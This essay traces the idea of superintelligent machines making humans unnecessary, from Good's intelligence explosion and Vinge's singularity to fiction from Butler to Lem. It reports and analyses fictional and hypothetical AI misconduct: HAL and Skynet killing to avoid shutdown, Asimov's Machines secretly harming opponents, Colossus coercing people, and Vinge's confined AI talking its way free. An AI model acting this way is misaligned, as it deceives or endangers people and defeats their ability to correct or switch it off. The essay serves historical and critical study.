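# Would machines that outthink humans find humans unnecessary? The idea in science fiction and in the debate on superintelligence

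## What the question asks and where the intelligence explosion comes from

The idea that machines might one day outthink people and then have no use for them runs through more than a century of science fiction. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have also debated it as a real possibility. They are debating superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field of thought. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats everyone. A superintelligence need not be conscious or have any feelings about people. *Machine Smart*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), traces the theme back to the golems of the Talmud, men made of clay.

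"Unnecessary" can mean at least three things here. Humans are unnecessary for work when machines do every job better or more cheaply. They are unnecessary to the machines when machines can maintain, power and reproduce themselves without human help. And they are treated as worthless when machines, or the people who command them, give human lives no weight in their decisions.

On an imaginary island, machines do every job, including repairs, more cheaply than the islanders could. But the builders wired the power station to shut down unless an islander turns a key each morning, so the machines cannot run without the islanders, even though nobody has to employ them. If the key were no longer required, the machines would not need the islanders for anything, but they might still give their lives great weight, much as grown children care for a parent they no longer depend on. Even if the machines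 gave those lives no weight, the islanders might still die of old age, because killing them would take effort and they might own nothing the machines want. Some further fact would have to put them in danger, such as the machines wanting the farmland. Being needed doesn't guarantee regard either, since a slave-owner needs his slaves and may care nothing for their lives.

Popular statements of the fear tend to skip these steps. GBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015), by a self-described sceptic, sums up the worry as machines that "will no longer need us" and will control us as we have dominated other species. It takes a separate argument to show that machines that do not need us would dominate us. Humans do not need most wild species, yet they protect some at great expense and wipe out others without noticing.

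### From Turing to Good

The British mathematician Alan Turing discussed the question in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. He argued that a digital computer can imitate any machine that takes in data and prints out results, so if the brain is such a machine, a computer with the right program would behave like a brain. He admitted that nobody knew how to write the program. Near the end he turned to arguments against thinking machines that come from simply disliking the idea, which he called irrational. A machine that can think "might think more intelligently than we do", he said, and even if people kept control by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would as a species "feel greatly humbled". He compared this with the chance that the pig or the rat might supersede us, which troubles nobody because it seems millions of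 years away. Thinking machines, he said, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years if they came at all.

Humiliation is a milder fate than any on the island, since a humbled species may still have its work and be able to turn the machines off. But Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes a darker prediction from another text of 1951. In it, Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", so that at some stage we should expect them to take control. He compared this to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. The mechanism that later writers took up, machines that design better machines, first appears in Muehlhauser's timeline eight years later, with the statistician I. J. Good.

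In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the printed version of a lecture at an IBM laboratory, Good (1959) supposed that engineers build a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, and set it to designing a better one. He thought an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. Whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Even in this first sketch, Good distinguished between machines making human work unnecessary and machines exterminating humans, and he thought the second would depend on the machines' aims.

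Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how such a machine might be reached. He thought the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One could then probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of the baby Newton or better for a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Human scientists "might have to take a back seat", and efficient robots would cause unemployment, though Good expected the machines to offer useful advice on that problem. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

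The most widely quoted version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could produce successors superior to itself. He thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, a runaway rise in machine intelligence that would leave people far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

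This argument is simple but falls short of a proof, though Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent*, an extract from a book by James Barrat, calls it a simple and elegant one. The definition implies that a machine which outdoes people at everything intellectual also outdoes them at designing machines, but not that each new design improves on the last by enough to cause an explosion. If every generation gained half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), and progress would level off even though every machine had designed a better one. An explosion needs gains that grow, or gains that hold steady while the generations follow one another ever faster. The process in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then do the same, is now called recursive self-improvement, and it takes growth models and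 measurements to determine whether it would explode or level off. In 1962 Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not.

Good's condition that the machine be docile is odd, because people would stay in control by following the machine's own instructions. Their control would depend on those instructions being honest, and Good did not say in this passage how anyone would ensure that. He went on to say it was curious that writers outside science fiction so seldom made the point, and that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* recalls one earlier example, Fredric Brown's one-page story "Answer" (1954), which opens as a technician solders the last connection between all the "monster" computers in the universe. The press of Good's day also asked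 whether machines would outwit people, and sometimes gave a reassuring answer. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, an article for the business magazine Fortune, Burck (1964) observed that even the lowest species can reproduce and live without human instruction, which no computer could do. This responds to the fear that machines will not need people, but not to a clerk's fear of losing his job.

Good took one example from fiction, a story he did not name, in which a machine refused to design a better machine because it did not want to lose its job. The machine is in the same position as the human inventor, who also stands to lose his place to what he builds. Good treated this as a small engineering difficulty. He had already raised it in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself. His solution both times was to let the machine improve itself instead, by growing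 larger or acquiring new equipment, until it had changed "out of all recognition". The machine can escape redundancy this way because it can add to its own parts, an option the human inventor in Good's scheme does not have.

Good opened with the hopeful claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. A few pages later he estimated what such a machine would be worth. An economist had put the value to the world of John Maynard Keynes at no less than 100,000 million pounds, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he added that the sign was uncertain, meaning the value might be negative, and he named "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant". He did not say which kind of redundancy he meant,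 but the contrast with survival suggests something worse than unemployment.

Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He may have underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but these errors do not affect his conditional argument about what would happen once such a machine existed.

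### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, quoted Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He complained that Good had caught the essence of the runaway without pursuing "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge used "the singularity" to mean the point after which superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled John von Neumann speaking of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary technical progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essential feature. He argued that animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster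 by trying things out in their heads. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from animals.

Vinge used this comparison to correct Good, arguing that people could no more count on using Good's machine as a tool than a rabbit or a chimpanzee can count on using a person as one. His remark exposes a weakness in Good's phrase "docile enough", since more intelligent beings are not usually disposed to take orders from less intelligent ones. But the comparison proves less than it seems to, because rabbits did not design humans and had no chance to shape what humans want. Vinge partly conceded this when he wrote that people are "the initiators" and are free to set the initial conditions, although, as with an avalanche, it may be hard to know which nudge is the right one.

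Vinge had little faith in the two obvious precautions. The first is to confine the machine. He compared this to being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with helpful advice that would also set you free. The second is to build rules into the machine's mind, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and that competition between people would favour the more dangerous machines without them. This second objection depends on human rivalry, not on any property of machines, so it would not apply in a world that restrained competition. Vinge thought such restraint was impossible because the economic and military advantage of each advance was too compelling.

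He was careful about timing because a friend had told him that AI enthusiasts had been making the same claim for thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The paper's abstract is bolder and predicts that the technological means will exist within thirty years, which would have been by 2023. The longer range does not expire until the end of 2030.

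Vinge wrote that the outcome could be "pretty bad", and he named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility. He also mentioned in passing a remark by K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made the case for nanotechnology, the building of machines on the scale of molecules. Drexler had suggested that governments with such technology might simply decide that they no longer needed citizens. His case differs from Good's explosion, in which machines control humanity's fate, because here other people make the decision and the machines may be perfectly docile.

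He thought extinction might not be the most frightening outcome. A superhuman world would still have uses for minds of roughly human level as components of larger ones, and some of these might be very like people except for a single-minded dedication that in his own day "would put them in a mental hospital". He thought the best that people could hope for was to become the superhuman minds themselves. Those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated benignly, perhaps with the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves.

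Vinge turned again to Good for reasons why the strong might be kind. He remembered that Good had proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Self-interest gives some support to the ordinary golden rule, because a neighbour whom you treat badly can retaliate. Under Good's rule, the inferior cannot retaliate, and the superior who might reward you has no obvious reason to. A machine might be kind because it suspects that something stronger will one day judge it by its record, but that is a weak reason. Vinge called the rule wonderful and paradoxical, said that most of his friends did not believe it, and admitted that its benefit was hard to put into words. He could not find where Good had written it and asked readers for help in his notes. His paper presents the rule as a recollection from the 1960s, without any argument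 Good may have had for it.

By Vinge's time, fiction and theory were borrowing freely from each other. Nine of the thirty sources he lists are works of fiction, two of them his own stories. He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel the coming change, as "an opaque wall across the future" beyond which their plots could not go. Vinge himself won Hugo Awards, one of the main prizes in science fiction, for novels such as *A Fire Upon the Deep*. You On AI Field Guide's *I. J. Good*, a web reference and not a strong source, reports that Good advised Stanley Kubrick on supercomputers for the film that became *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In a public lecture, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) mentions Turing's warning and Good's machine together with HAL 9000, the malign ship's computer in that film. The film and the theory may agree partly because Good contributed to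 both.

Good and Vinge left open whether intelligence can really run away in this fashion, and what the machines would want if it did. Later writers divide into five main camps:

- Superintelligent machines would be indifferent to humans. The Singularity Institute, a research group on AI risk, traced the danger to competition for scarce resources and not to malice, and the view leans on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
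- Machines would keep humans, because they would find them useful or would value them.
- Being replaced by machines is no loss, provided that the successors are worthy ones.
- People who command the machines would make other people unnecessary, as in Drexler's remark about governments.
- The fear comes from stories and from the human history of conquest, and tells us more about people than about machines.

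## Machines that replace people in fiction, 1863 to 1950

Writers imagined machines replacing people long before computers existed. The earliest stories feature machines that run on steam or clockwork, and draw mostly on Charles Darwin, whose *Origin of Species* (1859) helped readers picture one kind of creature displacing another. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a survey of early writing about machines that reproduce and evolve, Taylor and Dorin (2018) found a hint of the idea even before Darwin's book. The narrator of Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844) looks at industrial Manchester and calls machines making machines "the mystery of mysteries". Later writers disagreed about how long machines would need people and what would happen to people afterwards.

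### Butler's two answers

On 13 June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, under the name "Cellarius". Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand, compared the lever, which he took to be the ancestor of all machinery, with the engines of the steamship Great Eastern, and concluded that machines had developed far faster than any animal. In his view, usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection had shaped animals. Since people kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, he thought that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and that man would eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

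He expected this to be quite comfortable. People on the whole treat their animals kindly, he argued, and depend on them. The machines would depend on people to feed them, mend them, build their offspring and turn their dead into new machines. If mankind died out, the machines would be at least as badly off as the British if every animal in Britain died and no ship could bring more.

Sheep are a problem for this argument, because people depend on sheep and also eat them. Butler replied that machines could not eat us, and added that the human taste for meat had made the lower animals happier on balance. The example still weakens his case, because dependence gives an owner a reason to keep the flock going, but how each sheep is treated depends on what the owner needs it for.

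Butler also saw that the protection might run out. Machines would need people only until the machines had reproductive organs of their own, and people were working towards that because it was in their interest. Nothing would please the human race more, he joked, than "a fertile union between two steam engines". He did not describe what the machines would do with people after that. The later history of the horse suggests one possibility, since farmers who bought tractors stopped breeding most of their working horses, though they bore them no ill will. Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. If people objected that this was impossible, he wrote, their objection proved that human servitude had already begun.

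Butler recalled in a preface to *Erewhon* that this letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. In the letter, he assumed that a machine does not really reproduce until it can do so without help. He had dropped that requirement by the time the book appeared in 1872. In the chapters called "The Book of the Machines", he argued that a plant still has a reproductive system if it needs a bee to pollinate it, and that only some members of an ant colony breed. In the same way, machines of many kinds together already produce other machines, with people helping them reproduce as bees help plants.

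On this view, people are not safe just because machines need them. Taylor and Dorin describe the relation in *Erewhon* as parasitic, saying that the machines have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". Owners profit from better machines, so people spend ever more labour and thought on improving them, and this happens without the machines wanting anything. Butler feared that machines would also "so equalise men's powers" that physical weakness would no longer be a handicap, and that the human body would waste away over the generations. This physical decline is the weaker half of his case, because bodies change slowly under relaxed selection, while a population can lose a skill within a single lifetime. Later writers mostly kept the idea of decline but made it happen faster.

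Butler wrote in 1863 that machines' dependence on people would make the machines kind, but in 1872 he described the same dependence as the way they fed on their makers. In an 1865 letter called "Lucubratio Ebria", he instead described machines as extra limbs that make their owners more capable.

### Eliot and Forster on dependence

In George Eliot's *Shadows Of The Coming Race*, a chapter of her last book (1879), two friends argue about the question. The narrator has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the bad ones, and he fears that the human race will invent machines that leave it without work. His friend Trost answers that machines need people to build them, feed them and read their results. "When we cease, they cease," he says. The narrator points out that Trost himself expects better machines to need less attention. If that trend continues, some machine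 will eventually find its own fuel, repair itself and reproduce. Trost's argument is weak because it assumes that machines will always need people as they did in his day, and Burck's reassurance in Fortune, 85 years later, has the same weakness.

Trost has a better argument about work, which is that delicate machines will uncover so much to study that generations of stronger minds could not exhaust it. The narrator doubts that most people are fit for such lofty work, and has also imagined a machine that draws conclusions. Engineers will presumably improve it until it finds true premises too, and then machines would do the studying as well.

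Butler had imagined serene machines that might feel something like benevolence, but Eliot's machines feel nothing. In their parliament one instrument fires a current at another "entirely without animosity", and humans disappear because they are less fit to survive, without anyone deciding to get rid of them. The narrator teases Trost by calling consciousness an "idle parasite", and pictures a planet full of intricate activity with nobody there to enjoy it. He also admits that nobody really believes this. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article on this chapter, the critic Helen Small argues that Eliot predicted the coming debate better than she predicted the machines.

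In *The Machine Stops* (1909), E. M. Forster asked what happens if people lose the ability to look after themselves before machines fully acquire it. Nearly everyone lives underground in a small room, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, medicine, music and conversation. Forster introduces the first inhabitant as "a swaddled lump of flesh". People have forgotten that humans built the Machine. They worship it and threaten anyone who does not with "Homelessness", or expulsion to the surface.

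The Machine has a "mending apparatus" that repairs everything else. When the mending apparatus itself fails, the Machine needs a human engineer, but its own success has left none who know how to repair it. The underground civilisation dies, although the Machine never turns against anyone.

### The robots of R.U.R.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), machines kill people they still need. Čapek wrote it in Czech in 1920, and the English version dates from 1923. The play gave English the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. An island factory makes its robots from an artificial living substance rather than metal, mixing them a thousand at a time in a kneading trough and weaving their nerves and veins in a spinning mill. They look so human that a visitor, Helena Glory, mistakes the manager's robot typist for a girl and then the managers for robots.

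Domin, the general manager, tells Helena how the design came about. Old Rossum, a physiologist, wanted to make a real man to prove that God was no longer necessary. Young Rossum was an engineer who wanted a cheap worker. A man feels happy, plays the piano and likes going for a walk, but he needs none of this to weave or count, so young Rossum left it out. The robots have enormous intelligence and perfect memories, but no wishes. Helena thinks they should be paid, and the managers laugh because there is nothing a robot would want to buy.

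A robot costs 150 dollars, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier. It runs for three-quarters of a cent an hour and replaces two and a half workmen, so any factory without robots will go out of business. Alquist, the company's builder, objects that every worker in the world will be unemployed. Domin agrees but sees this as liberation. He says that within ten years goods will be practically free and people will live only to perfect themselves.

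Ten years later workers in America have revolted against the robots, other people have given the robots guns to suppress the revolt, and governments have bought robots for their armies. No children are being born. Dr Gall, who runs the factory's experiments, says that people are becoming "superfluous" and wonders whether Nature has taken offence. Unemployment does not make anyone infertile, so this does not explain the lack of births biologically. Čapek is more convincing about why production continues. The universities petition for limits, but the shareholders refuse, generals and manufacturers order more, and nobody dares to propose stopping because the public would stone him. As in *Erewhon*, each buyer gains from the purchase, but the result is ruinous when everyone buys.

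The revolt comes from a change in the robots' temperament rather than from their intelligence, since they had been clever for years without objecting to anything. Gall first planned to make them feel pain for a commercial reason, so that they would stop breaking their fingers in the machinery. Later, because Helena wanted them to be more like people, he secretly made them irritable. He changed only a few hundred, but these were enough to lead the others. One of them, Radius, tells Helena that he wants no master and wants to be master over people. Helena wonders whether this hatred is one of the human qualities that Gall gave them. The robots' manifesto calls man a parasite, which is what Butler had called the machines. It orders the robots to kill everyone, spare the factories and go back to work.

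The managers are calm at first because they think they can bargain. Robots cannot have children, and even the best wear out after about twenty years. The only formula for making more is in old Rossum's manuscript, which the managers keep in their strongbox. By the reasoning of Butler's letter, the robots' need for the formula should protect the managers, but a need protects people only if those who have it know about it and plan ahead. The robots give the order to kill without first securing the formula. The managers also have nothing to trade, because Helena burned the manuscript that morning in the hope of ending production. The robots spare only Alquist, because he works with his hands, and he spends the following year failing to rediscover the formula.

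The play ends with some hope that the robots will survive. Alquist discovers a young male and a young female robot who have become human enough to love each other, and the synopsis printed with the English version promises that "mankind is about to start afresh". That is generous, since the only human left is an old man and the promise depends on treating the couple as humanity's heirs. *RUR*, an introduction to the play on a Seton Hill University website, reports that Paul Selver merged two robots into one and considerably toned down the ending in his English translation. A companion page, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, quotes Čapek's complaint that critics paid too much attention to his device, when he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

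### Machines that design better machines

Čapek's robots do most of the labour of making new robots, but they follow a human recipe that only a human improves. Writers for the American pulp magazines removed this limit. In "Automata", which the British author S. Fowler Wright published in Weird Tales in 1929, machines first stop needing people to service them, then reproduce, and finally design their own offspring. According to Taylor and Dorin, Wright treats their takeover as the inevitable next stage of evolution. Wright compares people admiring early twentieth-century machinery to the first ape that pulled branches together for shelter and could not foresee a cathedral. Vinge later based his singularity on the same limit on foresight.

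John W. Campbell, an American who became one of the most influential editors in science fiction, used self-designing machines in "The Last Evolution" (1932). His humans and machines live together peacefully, with human creativity complementing the logic of machines that make no mistakes. When invaders from another solar system attack the Earth, the machines design a more intelligent machine to stop them, which leads to a series of increasingly sophisticated ones. The last two people console themselves that "the children of men" will go on. The final machine drives off the invaders, who by then have killed all the humans.

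This is recognisably Good's intelligence explosion, 27 years before he described it. But the stories are not evidence that the process would work, because an author can simply decide how much better each new machine is than the last.

Campbell also separated machines outgrowing humanity from humanity dying out, two events that people often conflate. Both happen in his work, but his machines do not kill anyone for being unnecessary. Other stories of the decade begin after humans have gone, and the robots' fate depends on whether they can reproduce. In Joseph E. Kelleam's "Rust" (1939), the surviving robots try to build more of their kind but corrode before they succeed, much as Čapek's robots would have done. In Robert Moore Williams's "Robots Return" (1938), robots have multiplied and evolved on a distant world for so long that they are surprised to learn that humans designed them.

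### Machines that care too much

In another group of stories, the machines don't need people but are devoted to them anyway. One is "The Machine", which Campbell published in 1935 under the name Don A. Stuart. A human-like race on another planet builds a thinking machine and has it make better versions of itself. The final version provides for everyone. Its dependants play games, pursue love affairs and worship it, and they lose their intelligence and their ability to look after themselves. The machine concludes that it is harming them and leaves the planet so that they can learn to live on their own again. Forster's ending suggests that such a departure could kill many people.

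In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), black robots called humanoids arrive in a small American town with one overriding instruction, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Their inventor gave them this instruction after his discoveries led to a catastrophic war on his own planet. The humanoids take over all the work, and then take away kitchen knives, carpenter's tools and steering wheels because someone might get hurt. They put people's safety above their wishes, and they operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. The main character, who used to sell ordinary household robots, learns to insist that he is perfectly happy. At the end of the story he sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

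The humanoids give enormous weight to human safety, so they do not treat people as worthless, but they give almost no weight to what people want to do with their lives. Their instruction is close to the aim that Good proposed for his machines in 1959, and Williamson had already shown that the results of such an instruction depend heavily on what the machines count as service.

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is the gentlest version, and Asimov leaves open whether its ending is happy. In 2052 four computers, called the Machines, each manage the economy of one region of the Earth. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices that they have begun to make small mistakes that harm people and companies connected with an anti-Machine movement. He suspects that members of the movement are disobeying the Machines' instructions to discredit them, and he wants to suppress it. Susan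 Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that the Machines are making the mistakes deliberately.

Her explanation starts from the First Law, which forbids every robot in Asimov's stories to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. The Machines have widened "a human being" to "humanity". They judge that humanity would suffer without their management, so they must keep their position, which they do by making a few opponents lose some money or a job. They keep the policy secret because it would anger people. Without human permission, they have turned a rule against harming any single person into one that lets them weigh some people's interests against everyone else's.

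Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because economic forces and the struggle for resources had always decided matters, and that the Machines will at least prevent wars. Her answer is weaker than it sounds, because unlike the weather or the trade cycle, which people also could not control, the Machines watch for opposition and quietly remove it.

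### What the stories have in common

Taylor and Dorin found that the most prominent theme was the fear that machines will displace humans as the dominant intelligent species. Several of the writers they studied imagined friendlier arrangements, but none found these fully convincing, and most thought the rise of intelligent machines inevitable. Only Čapek gave much attention to the possibility that people might control how the machines reproduce. Butler and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, who wrote a book of predictions in 1929, thought that people could probably keep control only by giving up technology altogether. Bernal preferred that people join the machines by replacing parts of their bodies, which resembles the best outcome Vinge later hoped for.

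Nearly all the authors expect machines to learn to run and repair themselves, and most expect them to reproduce. They agree far less about what happens to people. The outcomes range from slaughter in Čapek to suffocating care in Williamson, and vary with what each author supposed the machines would want.

The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because these authors read one another. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, and Butler suspected that Eliot had taken her chapter from *Erewhon*, though Taylor and Dorin say the truth is more complicated. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English, and for stories about self-reproducing and evolving machines, where a takeover is an obvious plot. They add that young white men wrote most of the works, which may have given the collection a dystopian bias. Eliot was an exception, a woman of 59 when her chapter appeared, but her narrator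 also expects the human race to go out "like the flame of a candle in the sunlight".

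## Computers, androids and Cylons since 1950

Once real computers existed, writers could put a thinking machine in charge of things their readers already worried about, such as missiles, spacecraft and telephone exchanges. In Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), every telephone in the world rings at once in 1975, because the network has grown enough connections to become a mind. A machine like this can do enormous harm without a body, but the author still has to give it a reason to do so.

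Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) wrote in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* that most shows about failing AI develop one theme, in which a massive AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. The *Terminator* films fit that theme well enough, but many other famous machines rule people, farm them, lose interest in them or look after them.

### Self-defence

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick directed and wrote with Clarke, the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. HAL talks pleasantly, plays chess with the astronauts Frank Poole and David Bowman, and watches over three colleagues in hibernation. Then HAL reports a fault in an antenna unit, but the astronauts can find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a small pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, who reads their lips through the window. HAL kills Poole during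 a spacewalk, turns off the sleepers' life support and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship, saying the mission "is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it". Boudry's *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* describes how Bowman gets in through the emergency airlock, using a simple physical mechanism that HAL cannot control. He then unscrews HAL's memory modules one by one.

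Kubrick left HAL's motives unclear, but Clarke explained them in the novel he wrote alongside the film. HAL's designers built it to report information accurately, and the mission's planners then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. LitCharts' study guide to *2001* attributes the false fault report to HAL's guilt over this lie, and the killings to the threat of disconnection, which for HAL is "tantamount to death". In the magazine Reactor's account, HAL reasons that it will no longer have to lie to the crew if the crew is dead. Both accounts trace HAL's behaviour to contradictory orders from people. The philosopher Dennett, in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, asked whether a computer could have the "guilty mind" that the law requires for murder. HAL would have a weak claim of self-defence, because the three sleeping astronauts had not threatened anyone.

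Skynet, the enemy in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), is a network of American defence computers. A soldier from the future explains that it came to see all humans as a threat, including those on its own side, and "decided our fate in a microsecond". It started a nuclear war and built machines to hunt the survivors. In 2029, losing to the human resistance, it sends one of these machines back to 1984 to kill the mother of the resistance's leader before he is born. In the second film (1991), as retold in The Conversation's *Terminator 2 in 3D reminds us what we've still to learn*, Skynet starts learning very quickly, people panic and try to shut it down, and it fires missiles at Russia, which fires back. KQED, the San Francisco broadcaster, puts the dead at three billion.

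HAL and Skynet kill people because people can still switch them off, not because the machines have no use for them. The off switch should protect humans, but it gives the machines a motive to kill, and it works only if people can use it before the machine finds out that they plan to.

KQED also mentions *WarGames* (1983), in which a defence computer nearly starts a world war without being hostile to people. A schoolboy who thinks he has broken into a games company's system challenges it to a game of nuclear war, and the computer treats the game as real. It calls off the attack after simulating every version of the war and finding no winner in any of them.

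In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity has spread through the world's computers and is taking over one country's nuclear weapons after another. It plans to wipe out humanity and survive the war in a secure data vault in South Africa. The scriptwriters hardly explain why. The Entity can't get into the vault without human help, so it demands that help from the hero, Ethan Hunt, and his team uses the demand to trap it on a storage device.

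### Rule for people's own good

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) became the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* in 1970. Charles Forbin has designed a computer to control America's nuclear missiles, on the theory that a machine without fear or anger will deter an attack more reliably than a president. The builders seal it inside a mountain, where nobody can tamper with it. Almost at once Colossus detects a similar Soviet machine, Guardian, and asks for a link. In the film the two begin with multiplication tables and within hours are exchanging mathematics that no scientist can follow. When the governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile, and one reaches its target in the Soviet Union before the humans give in.

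From then on Colossus governs. When Forbin's colleagues secretly try to disarm the missiles, Colossus detonates two of them in their silos, killing thousands. It offers the world either prosperity under its rule or "the peace of unburied death", and tells Forbin that he will come to love it.

Colossus obeys its instruction to prevent war. Its makers' mistakes were to assume that it would do so in the way they had in mind, and to make it impossible to switch off. It still needs people because it cannot build the larger machine it has designed, and it gets their labour by threatening them. In his letter of 1863, Butler assumed that machines which depend on people would treat them as a careful farmer treats livestock, but a machine with missiles has an easier way to get what it needs.

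Scott and Yampolskiy group Colossus with the humanoids of Williamson's "With Folded Hands" and with VIKI, the central computer in the film *I, Robot* (2004), because all three confine humanity to end conflict. This description fits VIKI best. VIKI concludes that people wage wars and poison the Earth, so robots must protect them from themselves by force, even if some people die. The Machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" reasoned similarly about humanity as a whole, but they only caused a few opponents to lose their jobs. Williamson's humanoids are more concerned with everyday dangers, such as kitchen knives, than with war. Scott and Yampolskiy also grade each fictional failure by its consequences. They give Colossus mental, emotional, social and cultural consequences but no physical ones, which understates the harm, since Colossus kills thousands of people.

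In *Teens in the Universe*, a Soviet film of 1974, this kind of care nearly wipes out a population. The people of a distant planet have built simple robots to work and higher-ranking robots to improve the simple ones. The higher robots decide to improve the people too, by removing every trait that seems to stand in the way of happiness. The procedure also removes the desire to have children, and the population dies out, except for the descendants of those who were on a space station. The robots value happiness but misunderstand what it depends on, so they cause harm without malice or indifference.

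### People as a resource

In *The Matrix* (1999), written and directed by the Wachowskis, a programmer called Neo discovers that his world is a computer simulation and that the real date is about two centuries later. Humans had fought a war against intelligent machines and blackened the sky to cut off their solar power, but the machines won. The machines now grow people in pods as, in KQED's words, "a mere power source", drawing energy from their bodies while the simulation occupies their minds.

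The physics doesn't work. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 97 watts and gives off nearly all of it as heat, so the machines would do better to burn the food. They also feed the liquefied dead to the living, which loses energy at every step. A rebel leader mentions in passing that the machines have "a form of fusion" too, which would presumably supply all the power. Within the story, though, people stay alive because the machines need them, but that need earns them no consideration, as with Butler's sheep. The second film (2003) weakens even this protection. Neo tells the program that designed the simulation that the machines cannot let humanity die, because they need it to survive. The program answers that there are levels of survival they are prepared to accept.

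"The Second Renaissance", a short animated film from the same series, gives the machines a better case. Humans built them as servants, and the conflict begins when a robot kills an owner who was about to destroy it. The exiled machines set up their own country, sell the world better and cheaper goods, and ask to join the United Nations. Human governments refuse, then blockade and bomb the country because they cannot compete with it.

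In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a computer called AM has no practical use for people but needs them as targets for its hatred. AM formed when three military supercomputers merged into a single mind, and it hates its makers for giving it a mind and nothing to do with it. It kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive underground to torture. When one of them kills the others to end their suffering, AM turns him into a shapeless creature that can't hurt itself.

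### Machines that leave and machines that stay

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem was more interested in machines that stop paying attention to people. In his "Lymphater's Formula" (1961), a scientist creates a superhuman mind, learns that it will make humanity obsolete, and destroys it. Lem dropped the threat in *Golem XIV* (1981), which consists of lectures by a supercomputer that the American military built to plan wars. Golem has no interest in strategy or in America's position in the world, so the generals pass it on to scientists. It tells them that evolution never aimed to produce humans, who are carriers for a genetic code and a temporary stage in the growth of intelligence. A related machine, Honest Annie, does not bother to talk to people.

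Golem also describes how a mind could climb above its own level. The levels are far apart, and a mind must cross the zones between them without knowing whether it will be able to think on the other side. This is recursive self-improvement without the smooth acceleration that Good expected, because each step is risky. In the end Golem goes silent, and its listeners cannot tell whether it has climbed higher or destroyed itself.

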